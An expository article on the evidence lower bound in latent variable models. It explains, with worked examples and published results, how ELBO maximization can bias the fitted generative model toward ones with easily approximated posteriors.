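# When the evidence lower bound improves by changing the model instead of the inference

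## Latent variable models and the evidence lower bound

A latent variable model is a probability model that explains observed data using quantities that were not observed. For symptoms recorded at a clinic, these might be illnesses; for the pixels of a photo, they might be a short list of numbers that may stand for pose or lighting. Researchers usually fit such a model by making the observed data as probable as they can, but computing that probability requires averaging over every possible setting of the missing quantities, which is seldom feasible. They therefore maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the data. The ELBO is the training objective of the variational autoencoder, a neural network model from 2013, and a textbook by Lu (2026) also presents it as the objective of diffusion models, which are behind many current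 image generators. The bound can rise because the model fits the data better, or because the model has changed so that its missing quantities are easier to infer approximately.

### A cough with two possible causes

Suppose a cough has two possible causes, flu and bronchitis, and a patient has each independently with probability 0.1. Each illness produces a cough with probability 0.8. A patient with both has no cough only if neither illness produces one, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A patient with neither illness never coughs. The numbers are invented, but this rule for combining causes, called the noisy-OR, is standard in diagnostic models.

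The observation x is "cough" or "no cough". The latent variable z is the unobserved pair of illnesses. The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each combination of illnesses before anyone looks at the symptom. The decoder, p(x|z), gives the probability of the symptom for each combination. Their product is the generative model, the joint distribution p(x, z) = p(z) p(x|z).

Averaging the decoder over the prior gives the marginal likelihood p(x), the probability the model assigns to the symptom when the illnesses are unknown. For a cough, flu alone contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, bronchitis alone contributes the same, and the two together contribute 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096. These sum to p(x) = 0.1536.

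Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, p(z|x) = p(x, z) / p(x), the distribution over illnesses once the symptom is known. A coughing patient has flu alone with probability 0.469, bronchitis alone with the same probability, and both with probability 0.0625, so the overall probability of flu is 0.531. A cough also makes the illnesses dependent. If a test rules out flu, bronchitis is certain, but if the test confirms flu, the probability of bronchitis drops to 0.118. Without a cough, flu and bronchitis stay independent, each with probability 0.022.

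### Why the posterior is usually out of reach

The sum for p(x) had four terms, but with n latent variables of m values each, it has mⁿ terms for every observation (*An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, 2025). In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) worked with a full-scale medical model of the same type as the cough example, with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Negative findings require little computation because the probability that no disease produces a given symptom is a product with one factor per disease, so the diseases stay independent. Positive findings make the diseases dependent, and the time needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of positive findings. Exact algorithms could handle roughly 20 positive findings, but the test cases had a median of 36. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated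 that the best exact method would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time.

Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, note that a single discrete latent variable with a moderate number of values can still be enumerated, but a continuous one turns the sum into an integral, which generally has no workable solution when the decoder is a neural network. The marginal likelihood and the posterior are hard to compute for the same reason. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) observes that the joint p(x, z) is easy to compute, so dividing it by p(x) would give the posterior, and dividing it by the posterior would give p(x).

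### The bound and its two forms

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a manageable distribution q(z|x) and keeps account of the error. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over z,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)],

where E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, lists the properties that matter: the divergence is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. The asymmetry has a practical consequence. If q gives any probability to a value that p rules out, the divergence is infinite, whereas q may ignore values that p allows and pay only a finite price.

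The bound follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. For every value of z that the posterior allows,

log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z|x).

Average both sides over q(z|x). The left side does not contain z, so it stays as it is. Subtracting and adding log q(z|x) on the right gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)].

The last average is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Since it cannot be negative, the other average cannot exceed log p(x), and that other average is the ELBO. Moving the divergence to the other side yields what may be called the posterior form:

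ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Alternatively, one can write p(x, z) as p(x|z) p(z) inside the ELBO and collect the terms that involve the prior. This yields the reconstruction form:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Both forms are rearrangements of the same average, so they are equal for every choice of q. Their KL divergences are different and easy to confuse. The one in the reconstruction form measures how far q is from the prior, while the one in the posterior form measures how far q is from the posterior.

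Software uses the reconstruction form because every term in it can be computed. The ELBO in this form is higher when q favors values of z that make the observation probable, and lower when q departs from the prior. The posterior form shows that the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO, called the inference gap, is exactly the divergence from q to the posterior, so the bound is tight when q equals the posterior. In the models of interest, only the difference between log p(x) and this divergence can be computed, not either one by itself. The ELBO recorded during training therefore cannot show which of the two has changed.

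### Variational families and the mean-field choice

In practice, q has to come from a restricted set of distributions, called the variational family. The most common choice is the mean-field family, in which the latent variables are independent given x, so q(z|x) is a product with one factor per variable.

For a patient without a cough, the restriction does not loosen the bound, because the posterior is itself a product. For a coughing patient, it does. The posterior rules out "neither illness", so q must give that combination zero probability or the divergence is infinite, and an independent q can do this only by giving one of the illnesses probability 1. The best independent q gives flu probability 1 and bronchitis probability 0.118, or the same values with the illnesses swapped, while the model's own posterior gives flu probability 0.531. In nats (units of the natural logarithm), log p(x)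 is −1.873 and the divergence to the posterior is 0.633, so the posterior form of the bound gives −2.506. The reconstruction form gives the same value, since the average log-probability of the cough is −0.202 and the divergence to the prior is 2.304.

### Expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM), the classical method for fitting latent variable models, raises this bound by alternating between two steps. The E step holds the model's parameters θ constant and computes a distribution over the latent variables for each observation. The M step holds those distributions constant and updates θ. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps maximize the same function, the ELBO. The E step maximizes it with respect to the distributions, and the M step with respect to θ.

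Suppose that 30% of the clinic's patients cough, about twice the share that the model predicts. The E step assigns flu a probability of 0.531 in each coughing patient and 0.022 in each of the others. If the M step can adjust only the priors, it sets the prior of flu to the average of these probabilities over all patients, 0.175, and does the same for bronchitis. The updated model predicts a cough in 26% of patients, much closer to the observed 30%.

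*Variational Bayesian Theory*, a thesis chapter on approximate learning, explains why a round of EM with an exact E step can never lower the likelihood. After the exact E step, the ELBO equals log p(x). The M step cannot lower the ELBO, and log p(x) is never below the ELBO, so log p(x) must end at least as high as it began. This argument depends on the ELBO equaling log p(x) before the M step. If q is restricted to a family that does not contain the posterior, the E step leaves a gap between the two. An M step may then raise the ELBO while lowering log p(x), provided that the gap shrinks by more than log p(x) falls.

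### The variational autoencoder

Exact EM needs a computable posterior, and approximate EM needs a separate optimization for every observation. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, removed both requirements with the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its prior is a standard Gaussian over a vector z, with no parameters to learn. The decoder, a neural network with parameters θ, takes z and outputs, for instance, the probability that each pixel of an image is white. The encoder, or inference network, is another neural network, with parameters φ. It takes x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of z. These define q(z|x) as a Gaussian with independent coordinates, which makes the variational family mean-field.

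A training step takes a small batch of observations, 100 in the original experiments, and passes each through the encoder. It then draws standard Gaussian noise ε and sets z = μ + σε. This makes z a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so the ELBO can be differentiated through z with respect to φ. The decoder computes the log-likelihood of the observation given z, and the divergence from q to the prior has an exact formula, the sum over coordinates of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). Gradient ascent then updates θ and φ together in a small step. The model therefore changes at each step even if the encoder has not reached the best available q. The decoder is trained on values of z sampled from the encoder's q, whether or not the exact posterior would have favored them.

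When Kingma and Welling introduced the Gaussian encoder, they assumed that the true posterior, though intractable, is approximately Gaussian with approximately independent coordinates. At the start of training, this is a guess about a model whose decoder has not learned anything. Whether it holds later depends on which decoder training produces.

Using one encoder for all observations is called amortization, because the work of training the network is spread over every x it will process. *Variational Laplace Autoencoders* (2022) contrasts it with the older procedure, which finds the best q for each observation before updating the generative model. The encoder replaces that search with a single pass, but its output for a particular x may be worse than the best distribution in the family.

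### Approximation gap and amortization gap

The inference gap therefore has two sources, and Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, gave them the names now in use. Let q* be the member of the variational family that comes closest to the posterior for a given x, and let q be what the encoder outputs. Then

approximation gap = log p(x) − ELBO(q*),

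amortization gap = ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q),

and the two add up to the inference gap. The 0.633 nats lost on the coughing patient are pure approximation gap, because no independent distribution does better. A more flexible family could close it. An amortization gap calls for a better encoder, or for extra optimization on each observation.

To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For each of 1,000 training images, they then optimized a mean and variance for that image alone, without the encoder, to estimate q*. They could not compute log p(x) exactly, so they used the higher of two sampling-based lower bounds, and the approximation gap may therefore be slightly larger than they report. The estimated log p(x) averaged −89.80 nats, the ELBO with the individually optimized Gaussians averaged −91.23, and the ELBO with the encoder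 averaged −92.57. The approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34. Their sum is 2.77 nats, which means that the bound understated the probability of a typical image by a factor of about 16.

### The posterior of the current model

Both gaps are measured relative to p(z|x), known in the literature as the true posterior. It is "true" only in the sense that it follows from the current generative model by Bayes' rule. It need not describe the process that produced the data, and it can change when the model changes.

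Changing θ alters p(x) and, in general, the posterior p(z|x), because θ determines the decoder and, in some models, the prior. The standard accounts make this easy to miss. According to *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, maximizing the ELBO raises the likelihood of the data and shrinks the divergence to the posterior by making q a closer approximation. That explanation of the smaller divergence is right if the posterior is fixed. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) includes the necessary condition that only q changes, in which case log p(x) is constant and any gain in the ELBO is an equal reduction in the divergence. The survey *Autoencoders* (2020) omits this condition and describes log p(x) as independent of both θ and φ, although it is independent only of φ.

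In the single EM round at the clinic, the posterior probability of flu in a coughing patient rose from 0.531 to 0.556 after the priors rose from 0.1 to 0.175, although the patient had not changed. In a VAE, the posterior can shift this way at every gradient step, while the encoder is still learning to approximate it. The divergence between the encoder and the posterior can fall because either one has moved toward the other.

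## How the bound can rise by changing the model

Training maximizes the ELBO over a whole data set, so the objective is an average. Let p_data(x) be the distribution that the observations come from, and E_data an average over it. Averaging the posterior form of the bound and reversing its sign gives the quantity that training minimizes:

−E_data[ELBO] = H(p_data) + KL(p_data(x) ‖ p(x)) + E_data[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))].

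The entropy H(p_data) depends only on the data, so it stays constant during training. The middle term measures fit and reaches zero when the model reproduces the data distribution. The last term, the posterior-matching term, is the average inference gap. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto caption the two parts "How well the model fits the data" and "The inaccuracy of inference".

The decoder parameters θ affect both the log-likelihood and the gap between it and the bound. A change to the decoder that lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.1 nats but narrows the average gap by 0.3 nats therefore raises the average bound by 0.2 nats.

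### The decoder's gradient

The same split appears in the gradient that updates the decoder. For one observation, with q held constant,

∇θ ELBO = E_q[∇θ log p(x, z)] = ∇θ log p(x) + E_q[∇θ log p(z|x)].

Software computes the middle expression. It samples z from the encoder and adjusts θ to make that z and the observation jointly more probable. Writing the joint as p(x) p(z|x) gives the expression on the right. Its first part is the gradient of maximum likelihood. Its second part raises the posterior probability of the sampled values, just as if they were labels for the observation and the model's posterior were being trained to predict them.

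The second part, the average of ∇θ log p(z|x), would be zero if the samples came from the posterior, because the posterior's probabilities always sum to one and any change in θ that raises some of them lowers others. This is why an exact E step in EM works. When q differs from the posterior, the average is generally not zero, and each update both improves the fit and moves the posterior toward q. This effect is part of the ordinary ELBO gradient, so it needs no added penalty or special architecture.

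### Two hidden bits

A model with two hidden bits is small enough to work out completely. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let x = z₁ XOR z₂, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Then x is also a fair coin flip, so log p(x) = log ½ ≈ −0.693 for either value.

Given x = 1, the bits are either (0, 1) or (1, 0), with probability ½ each, so one bit determines the other. As with the coughing patient, an independent q must assign zero probability to the combinations that the posterior rules out, here (0, 0) and (1, 1), which requires fixing both bits. The optimal q is therefore a point mass on one of the two allowed pairs. The divergence is then log 2 = 0.693, and the ELBO is −1.386. Both values are the same for x = 0.

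Two other decoders also make x a fair coin flip. One copies the first bit, x = z₁. Its posterior fixes z₁ and leaves z₂ a fair coin, so the two bits are independent and q can match the posterior. The other generates x independently of both bits, so its posterior equals the prior.

| Decoder | log p(x) | Inference gap | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = z₁ XOR z₂ | −0.693 | 0.693 | −1.386 |
| x = z₁ | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
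| x independent of z₁ and z₂ | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

Suppose the XOR model generated the data. Observations of x alone could never establish this, because all three models predict the same data. Maximum likelihood therefore ranks them equally, but the ELBO penalizes the true model by 0.693 nats per observation.

A decoder can also change gradually from XOR to copying without any loss of fit. If it copies z₁ with probability t and applies XOR otherwise, x remains a fair coin flip for every t, and the best independent q leaves a gap of log(2/(1 + t)). The gap is 0.598 at t = 0.1, 0.288 at t = 0.5 and zero at t = 1, so the ELBO rises as the decoder copies z₁ more often.

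The same margin can outweigh a bad fit. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, but a decoder ignores the bits and outputs 1 with probability 0.9. Its average log-likelihood is only −1.204, but its bound is tight, so its ELBO is also −1.204, well above the −1.386 of the true XOR model. Training would not stop at that decoder, because moving its output probability to 0.5 improves the ELBO further. The comparison shows only how much fit a tight model can lose before the XOR model scores higher, which in this example is 0.693 nats per observation.

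### Two hidden chains

The likelihood in the XOR example is indifferent between models, so nothing pulls against the gap. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, a 2008 study that became a book chapter in 2011, examined a case where the likelihood does have a preferred answer. Theirs is a state-space model, which explains a time series by hidden states that evolve from one step to the next. It has two independent hidden chains and two time steps, hence four latent variables. Write z with subscripts k and t for chain k at time t:

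z_{k,1} ~ N(0, s/(1 − λ²)),

z_{k,2} = λ z_{k,1} + noise of variance s,

x_t = z_{1,t} + z_{2,t} + noise of variance r.

The parameter λ is the persistence of the chains. At λ = 0 each step is unrelated to the last, and near λ = 1 the chains drift slowly. All the distributions are Gaussian, so the likelihood and the posterior have exact formulas, and the peak of the ELBO can be compared directly with the peak of the likelihood.

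The posterior has two kinds of dependence. Within each chain, the states at neighboring times depend on each other through λ. Between chains, the two states at the same time depend on each other because only their sum affects the observation, so if one is higher than expected, the other is probably lower. Turner and colleagues compared three restricted forms of q. The mean-field form drops both dependencies. The chain-factored form keeps the dependence through time but treats the chains as independent. The time-factored form keeps the dependence between chains but treats the two times as independent.

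The derivation, from Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, uses the posterior's precision matrix Λ, the inverse of its covariance. Its diagonal entries are 1/s + 1/r. The entry for two chains at the same time is 1/r, the entry for two times in the same chain is −λ/s, and the rest are zero. The best factored Gaussian has the posterior's means, and the precision of each factor is the matching block of Λ. The divergence then reduces to a ratio of determinants:

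gap = ½ log(product of the determinants of the blocks / det Λ).

To find det Λ, replace the two chains by their sum and their difference, which separates the matrix into independent pieces. The difference between the chains contributes the eigenvalues (1 − λ)/s and (1 + λ)/s, since the observations carry no information about it. The sum contributes the same two values, each increased by 2/r. Multiplying all four gives

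det Λ = γ/(s⁴r²), where γ = (1 − λ²)((2s + r)² − λ²r²).

The mean-field form has four blocks, each equal to (s + r)/(sr). The chain-factored form has two blocks with determinant ((s + r)² − λ²r²)/(s²r²), and the time-factored form has two with determinant (2s + r)/(s²r). Substituting these gives

mean-field gap = ½ log[(s + r)⁴/(r²γ)],

chain-factored gap = ½ log[((s + r)² − λ²r²)²/(r²γ)],

time-factored gap = ½ log[(2s + r)²/γ].

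(The published formulas have λ instead of λ² in the last term of γ, a misprint that the determinant corrects.)

Turner and colleagues took λ = 0.9, s = 0.19 and r = 0.43 as the true values in their main illustration. With these values, the gaps are 1.06 nats for mean-field, 0.56 for chain-factored and 0.96 for time-factored. Setting λ to zero with the noise unchanged shrinks them to 0.10, 0.10 and 0. A smaller λ fits the data worse but tightens all three bounds, so the ELBO peaks at a λ below 0.9. With unlimited data and the two noise variances fixed at their true values, the peak is at about 0.74 for the mean-field and time-factored forms and 0.82 for the chain-factored one, according to the formulas.

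This error is larger than it looks because the chain's effective memory is −1/log λ steps, which falls from about 9.5 at the true value to about 3 at 0.74. Turner and colleagues point out that scientists often fit these models to support a claim about a parameter, such as the claim that natural scenes vary slowly. A bound that tightens as λ falls biases the estimate against that claim.

### The slope of the gap

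At the peak of the ELBO, its slope is zero, so the slope of log p(x) must equal the slope of the gap. A gap of half a nat can therefore distort the parameter estimates considerably if it changes quickly with θ, whereas a gap of 100 nats would not affect them if it were the same for every θ. Turner and colleagues describe the requirement as being "equally tight everywhere", and their observation-noise results support this. The table gives the gap at the true parameter values, its slope there with respect to each parameter, and the estimate from learning that parameter alone on unlimited data.

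| Form of q | Gap (nats) | Slope in λ | Estimate of λ (true 0.90) | Slope in r | Estimate of r (true 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1.06 | 5.07 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| Chain-factored | 0.56 | 3.65 | 0.82 | −0.92 | 1.15 |
| Time-factored | 0.96 | 5.07 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The mean-field bound is the loosest of the three, but it recovers the observation noise almost perfectly. The chain-factored bound is the tightest, but it gives more than two and a half times the correct value. When observation noise is low, the sum of the two chains is nearly known, which makes them strongly dependent. The chain-factored q treats them as independent, so it is least accurate when noise is low, and maximizing its bound biases the noise estimate upward. The time-factored q keeps the dependence between chains but ignores dependence through time, which matters more when the observations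 are noisy, so maximizing its bound biases the estimate downward. The mean-field q ignores both kinds of dependence, and at these values the two biases almost cancel.

The mean-field and time-factored estimates of λ agree exactly, although one bound is looser than the other. The two bounds differ by an amount that does not depend on λ, so they peak at the same value of λ.

A given slope of the gap moves an estimate further when the data determine the parameter weakly, because the likelihood is then less sharply peaked. To a first approximation, the shift is the slope of the gap divided by the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. That curvature is about 40 per series for λ but only 1.3 for r, so a slope of 3.65 moves λ by less than a tenth, while a slope of 0.32 reduces r by more than a third.

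Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison over many true values of λ and r, and the results do not support a general recommendation of mean-field. The chain-factored form always gave the least biased λ. Mean-field underestimated the observation noise when λ and r were both small and overestimated it when both were large. It was the best choice for estimating the noise only in a fairly large region between these extremes. When they learned λ and r together, the errors were often very large and mean-field lost its advantage. Learning all three parameters at once made the errors larger still. They expect the problem to grow with longer series and more chains, because the posterior then contains more dependence that q omits.

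Faulty optimization does not explain these errors. Turner and colleagues located the peaks by grid search, gradient ascent and variational EM, and the three methods agreed except in a few cases with several peaks, where the result depended on the starting point. A user also cannot correct the bias from the fitted values alone, because several different sets of true parameters led to the same values.

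Zero-temperature EM, which replaces q with the single most probable setting of the latent variables, did worse than all three bounds. Its estimate of λ was the same as the mean-field estimate, but its estimate of the observation noise went to zero. This happens because some setting of the latent variables always reproduces the observations perfectly, and shrinking the noise then improves the objective without limit. Averaging over a spread of latent values, even one that is too narrow, prevents this.

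### Decoder weights at right angles

The models above have a fixed rule for combining the hidden states. The technical report also considers learning that rule, in a factor analysis model where two standard Gaussian latent variables produce a two-dimensional observation, x = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + noise of variance r. Here w₁ and w₂ are vectors of decoder weights. For an independent q, the determinant formula gives

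gap = ½ log[ab/(ab − (w₁·w₂)²)], where a = r + |w₁|² and b = r + |w₂|².

The gap is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. For vectors of length 1 and r = 0.1, it is 0.27 nats at an angle of 45 degrees and 0.88 nats when they are parallel.

If training can adjust both the lengths and the directions of the weights, the XOR example applies again. Rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged, so many pairs of weight vectors give the same p(x), and one of those pairs is always at right angles. If the true model's weights are 45 degrees apart, the model with perpendicular weights fits equally well but has a higher ELBO, because it has no gap between the ELBO and log p(x). The ELBO has a similar but less exact bias when the decoder is a neural network.

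### When more data does not help

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood is consistent under fairly broad conditions, but maximizing the ELBO may not be, because each new series adds its own gap as well as its own log-likelihood. Doubling the data doubles both, so the ELBO's peak stays in the same place.

Wang and Titterington (2004), in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations*, proved that the mean-field estimator for linear state-space models is not always consistent, although it is consistent if the noise variances in the system are small enough. The same is true of the variational Bayes estimator, which also replaces the fixed parameters with an approximate distribution. According to *Structured Variational Inference in Bayesian State-Space Models*, the inconsistency concerns the emission parameter,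 which governs how the hidden state produces the observation. This inconsistency led Barber and Chiappa, in 2007, to an approximation that keeps the dependence among the hidden states and separates them only from the static parameters.

Someone who judges a state-space model by its forecasts could easily miss an error in λ as large as the one in the table. *A Note on the Accuracy of Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (2021) compared common variational methods over a broad range of these models and found a clear ranking in how accurately they recovered the fixed parameters. Methods that did not approximate the hidden states were more accurate than methods that did, but the differences in predictive accuracy were often small.

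### Components that drop out

Turner and colleagues cite a 2001 note by the physicist David MacKay, *A problem with variational free energy minimization*, as a related case. Mixture models describe data as coming from several clusters, or components, and the note concerns a variational fit that prunes some components, so that they no longer explain any data. Variational Bayes treats the components' parameters as uncertain, with a prior and a posterior. A component that explains no data has a posterior equal to its prior, which q can match without lowering the bound.

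Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same thing in small neural networks with a distribution over their weights. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on a housing data set, using a mean-field q. In 39 of the units, q was concentrated at zero for the outgoing weight and matched the prior for the incoming weights. When a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output, so the data carry no information about them, and their posterior, given that zero, is the prior. A unit has many incoming weights and only one outgoing weight, so switching it off removes the divergence penalty for many weights and leaves it for only one.

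As a result, the network's predictions got worse. Their log-likelihood rose at first and then fell on both the training and test data, even though the variational objective improved steadily. Overfitting does not explain the fall, because it would have raised the log-likelihood on the training data.

To rule out a bad starting point as the cause, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with known weights and started q at those weights with low uncertainty. Units still dropped out, though fewer did with 100 data points than with 5. With so little data, a correct posterior would be very unsure of most outgoing weights, not confident that they are zero.

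They also compared three families of q, each containing the one before: Gaussians with fixed variances, Gaussians with learned variances, and Gaussians with full correlations within a layer. On a data set about yachts, the average test log-likelihood fell from −0.70 to −1.00 to −2.26 as the family grew. The fixed-variance family cannot prune, because it cannot put all its probability on a weight being zero. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller two families used a technique for reducing gradient noise that was unavailable for the largest. Learned variances also did slightly better than fixed ones on two of the six data sets. Still, the comparison agrees with the state-space result that a richer q does not guarantee a better model.

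Unlike in the earlier examples, the exact posterior over weights does not change within a training run, because the network's prior and likelihood are fixed. Maximizing the bound fits q to a part of that posterior that it can approximate easily. In a VAE, by contrast, training the decoder changes the posterior itself.

### When the ELBO leads to maximum likelihood

In *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, Rohleff and Schropp (2026) worked out conditions under which the discrepancy disappears for nonlinear mixed-effects models, which are used in drug development. In these models, each patient has individual parameters, such as the rate at which the body absorbs a drug, and these are the latent variables z. The population parameters θ describe how the individual parameters vary across patients and how noisy the measurements are. Regulators and drug developers compare such models by their likelihood,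 so an algorithm that maximizes something else is of limited use to them.

Their ELBO algorithm alternates between a few gradient steps on an encoder, which outputs a Gaussian for each patient, and an update of θ. Let ELBO*(θ) be the bound with the best available Gaussian for every patient. The first theorem states that θ converges to the stationary points of ELBO*, meaning the points where its gradient is zero. It assumes a smooth, bounded model, a locally unique best Gaussian for each patient, suitably decreasing step sizes, and encoder training accurate enough for the encoder's error to vanish. At such a point,

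∇θ log p(x) = ∇θ (approximation gap),

which is the balance of slopes from the state-space example, now for all the parameters at once. The point is also stationary for the likelihood only if the gradient of the approximation gap is zero there. This holds if the Gaussian family contains the true posteriors for every θ, because the gap is then always zero.

In practice the encoder's error does not vanish. An encoder that takes a fixed number of gradient steps of fixed size keeps fluctuating around the best Gaussians, and a single network may also be unable to produce them for every patient. When a distance δ remains between the encoder's outputs and the best Gaussians, the second theorem guarantees only that the algorithm brings the gradient of ELBO* down to a constant times δ. Near a well-behaved maximum, if δ is small, the error in θ is also at most proportional to δ.

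The distance δ grows with the square root of the encoder's shortfall in the ELBO, which is the amortization gap plus any loss from incomplete training. A small gap is therefore less reassuring than it appears, since cutting the amortization gap by a factor of 100 improves the guarantee on θ by a factor of only 10.

The final algorithm in the paper changes how the encoder's output is used to update θ. For each patient, it draws K values of z from a heavy-tailed distribution centered on the encoder's output and weights each value by its joint probability with the data divided by the probability of drawing it. These weighted averages approximate averages under the true posterior, for which the unwanted part of the gradient is zero. By the third theorem, the remaining gradient of the log-likelihood is at most a constant divided by K, and if K grows fast enough during training, θ converges to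 stationary points of the likelihood. The theorem assumes that the estimates stay within a bounded region. It doesn't assume that the encoder was trained well, although a poor encoder makes the constant larger.

Rohleff and Schropp checked the theorems using 10 measurements of theophylline, an asthma drug, from each of 12 people. The model has three latent variables per person and eight population parameters, few enough to compute the exact likelihood and the best Gaussians numerically. Using a Gaussian family did almost no harm for this model, since the approximation gap was 0.06 nats over the whole data set and the maximum of ELBO* agreed with the maximum likelihood estimate to three digits.

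The encoder mattered more. At the end of the ELBO run, it was 3.16 nats short of the best Gaussians, and the gradient of the log-likelihood had length 3.5, whereas it would be zero at a maximum. The log-likelihood was still only slightly below its maximum, at −167.97 compared with −167.83. With importance weighting and K = 10, the encoder still fell 2.05 nats short, but the gradient shrank to 0.25 and the log-likelihood matched the maximum to two decimals. The encoder's remaining errors had much less influence on θ.

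## Which models a given encoder family favors

A Gaussian encoder family did little harm to the theophylline estimates because it nearly contained the model's true posteriors. In *VAE Approximation Error*, Shekhovtsov, Schlesinger and Flach (2022) asked which generative models have posteriors that lie exactly inside a given encoder family, and called these models the consistent set. The bound can be tight only for models in this set, so training pulls the decoder toward the set whenever the best-fitting model lies outside it.

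Let L(θ) be the average log-likelihood of the data and F(θ) the average inference gap that remains with the best available encoder. Training maximizes L(θ) − F(θ), and F is zero exactly on the consistent set. Shekhovtsov and colleagues picture the ELBO optimum as lying between the maximum-likelihood model and the best-fitting consistent model. A short argument makes "between" precise. Call the three models θ_ELBO, θ_ML and θ_C. The ELBO of θ_C equals its log-likelihood, and θ_ELBO has at least as high an ELBO, so it fits the data at least as well as θ_C. Its ELBO is also at least as high as that of θ_ML, which means that

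L(θ_ML) − L(θ_ELBO) ≤ F(θ_ML) − F(θ_ELBO).

The left side cannot be negative, so the trained model's inference gap is no larger than that of θ_ML. The trained model's fit is worse than that of θ_ML by at most the difference between their gaps. If θ_ML is itself consistent, the two models fit equally well.

### What a tight bound requires

The main theorem concerns exponential families, which include the Gaussian, Bernoulli and multinomial distributions. In such a family, the log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features of the variable, plus a normalizing term. For a VAE, the networks supply the weights:

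log p(x|z) = f(z)·ν(x) − A(z) + log h(x),

log q(z|x) = g(x)·ψ(z) − B(x) + log h′(z).

Here ν(x) and ψ(z) are the features, f is the decoder network, g is the encoder network, A and B are normalizing terms, and h and h′ are fixed functions. If the pixels are binary, ν(x) is the list of pixels. If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with independent coordinates, ψ(z) contains each coordinate of z and its square.

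Theorem 1 states that if q(z|x) equals the true posterior for every x and z, both networks must be linear in the other side's features:

f(z) = Wψ(z) + u and g(x) = Wᵀν(x) + v,

with a single matrix W shared between them. Statisticians call such conditional distributions generalized linear models. The joint distribution is then

log p(x, z) = ν(x)·Wψ(z) + u·ν(x) + v·ψ(z) + log h(x) + log h′(z) + constant.

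When the bound is tight, the decoder and encoder describe the same joint distribution. In the decoder's form, for fixed z, log p(x, z) is a weighted sum of the features ν(x), plus log h(x) and a constant. In the encoder's form, for fixed x, it is a weighted sum of the features ψ(z), plus log h′(z) and a constant. Only a function that is linear in each set of features separately can satisfy both descriptions, and the matrix W holds its coefficients. Shekhovtsov and colleagues take the formal version from a 1991 theorem by Arnold and Strauss.

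This result does not depend on the number of layers. A deep decoder can represent a nonlinear f, but a model with a nonlinear f is outside the consistent set, however deep the encoder is. A richer list of features ψ(z) does enlarge the set. For example, an encoder that allows pairs of bits to depend on each other adds the products of those bits to ψ(z), and the consistent joint distributions may then contain terms that combine one observed variable with two latent ones. The theorem does not cover encoders outside exponential families, such as normalizing flows, which pass simple noise through a series of invertible transformations.

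A noisy XOR decoder is an example of a model the theorem excludes. Its log-odds for x depend on the product of the two bits (coded as −1 and 1). This product is not a linear function of the bits, so no encoder with independent bits can match the model's posterior.

A linear decoder is not always sufficient either. Shekhovtsov and colleagues conclude that if the decoder is linear in ψ(z) and the encoder can represent every linear map, the best ELBO has no approximation error. However, the joint distribution in Theorem 1 implies a particular prior over z, whereas a VAE usually fixes the prior in advance. Suppose one observed bit has log-odds w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + u, and the two latent bits have an independent prior. The posterior given x = 0 is proportional to the prior divided by 1 + exp(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + u). It splits into one factor per bit only if w₁ or w₂ is zero, so with this fixed prior, a consistent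 decoder for a single observed bit can use at most one latent bit. Otherwise the latent bits become dependent once x is observed, as flu and bronchitis did.

### Gaussian and binary latent variables

VAEs for images often use a Gaussian decoder with the same noise on every pixel and a Gaussian encoder with independent coordinates. Theorem 1 then allows a decoder mean that is linear in the coordinates of z and their squares. The squares must be absent, because otherwise the coefficient of a squared coordinate in the log-posterior would be linear in x. It would then be positive for some x, and the posterior density would grow without limit instead of integrating to one.

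This leaves a decoder whose mean is linear in z and an encoder whose mean is linear in x, with the same variances for every image. The joint distribution is then Gaussian, and so is p(x). With a standard Gaussian prior, the decoder's weight vectors must also be orthogonal, by the same calculation as in the factor analysis example. Shekhovtsov and colleagues argue that a Gaussian is too simple to describe realistic images, so the pull toward the consistent set is harmful for such data.

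If the pixels and the latent variables are both binary and the encoder treats the latent bits as independent, the consistent joint distribution is

p(x, z) ∝ exp(xᵀWz + u·x + v·z).

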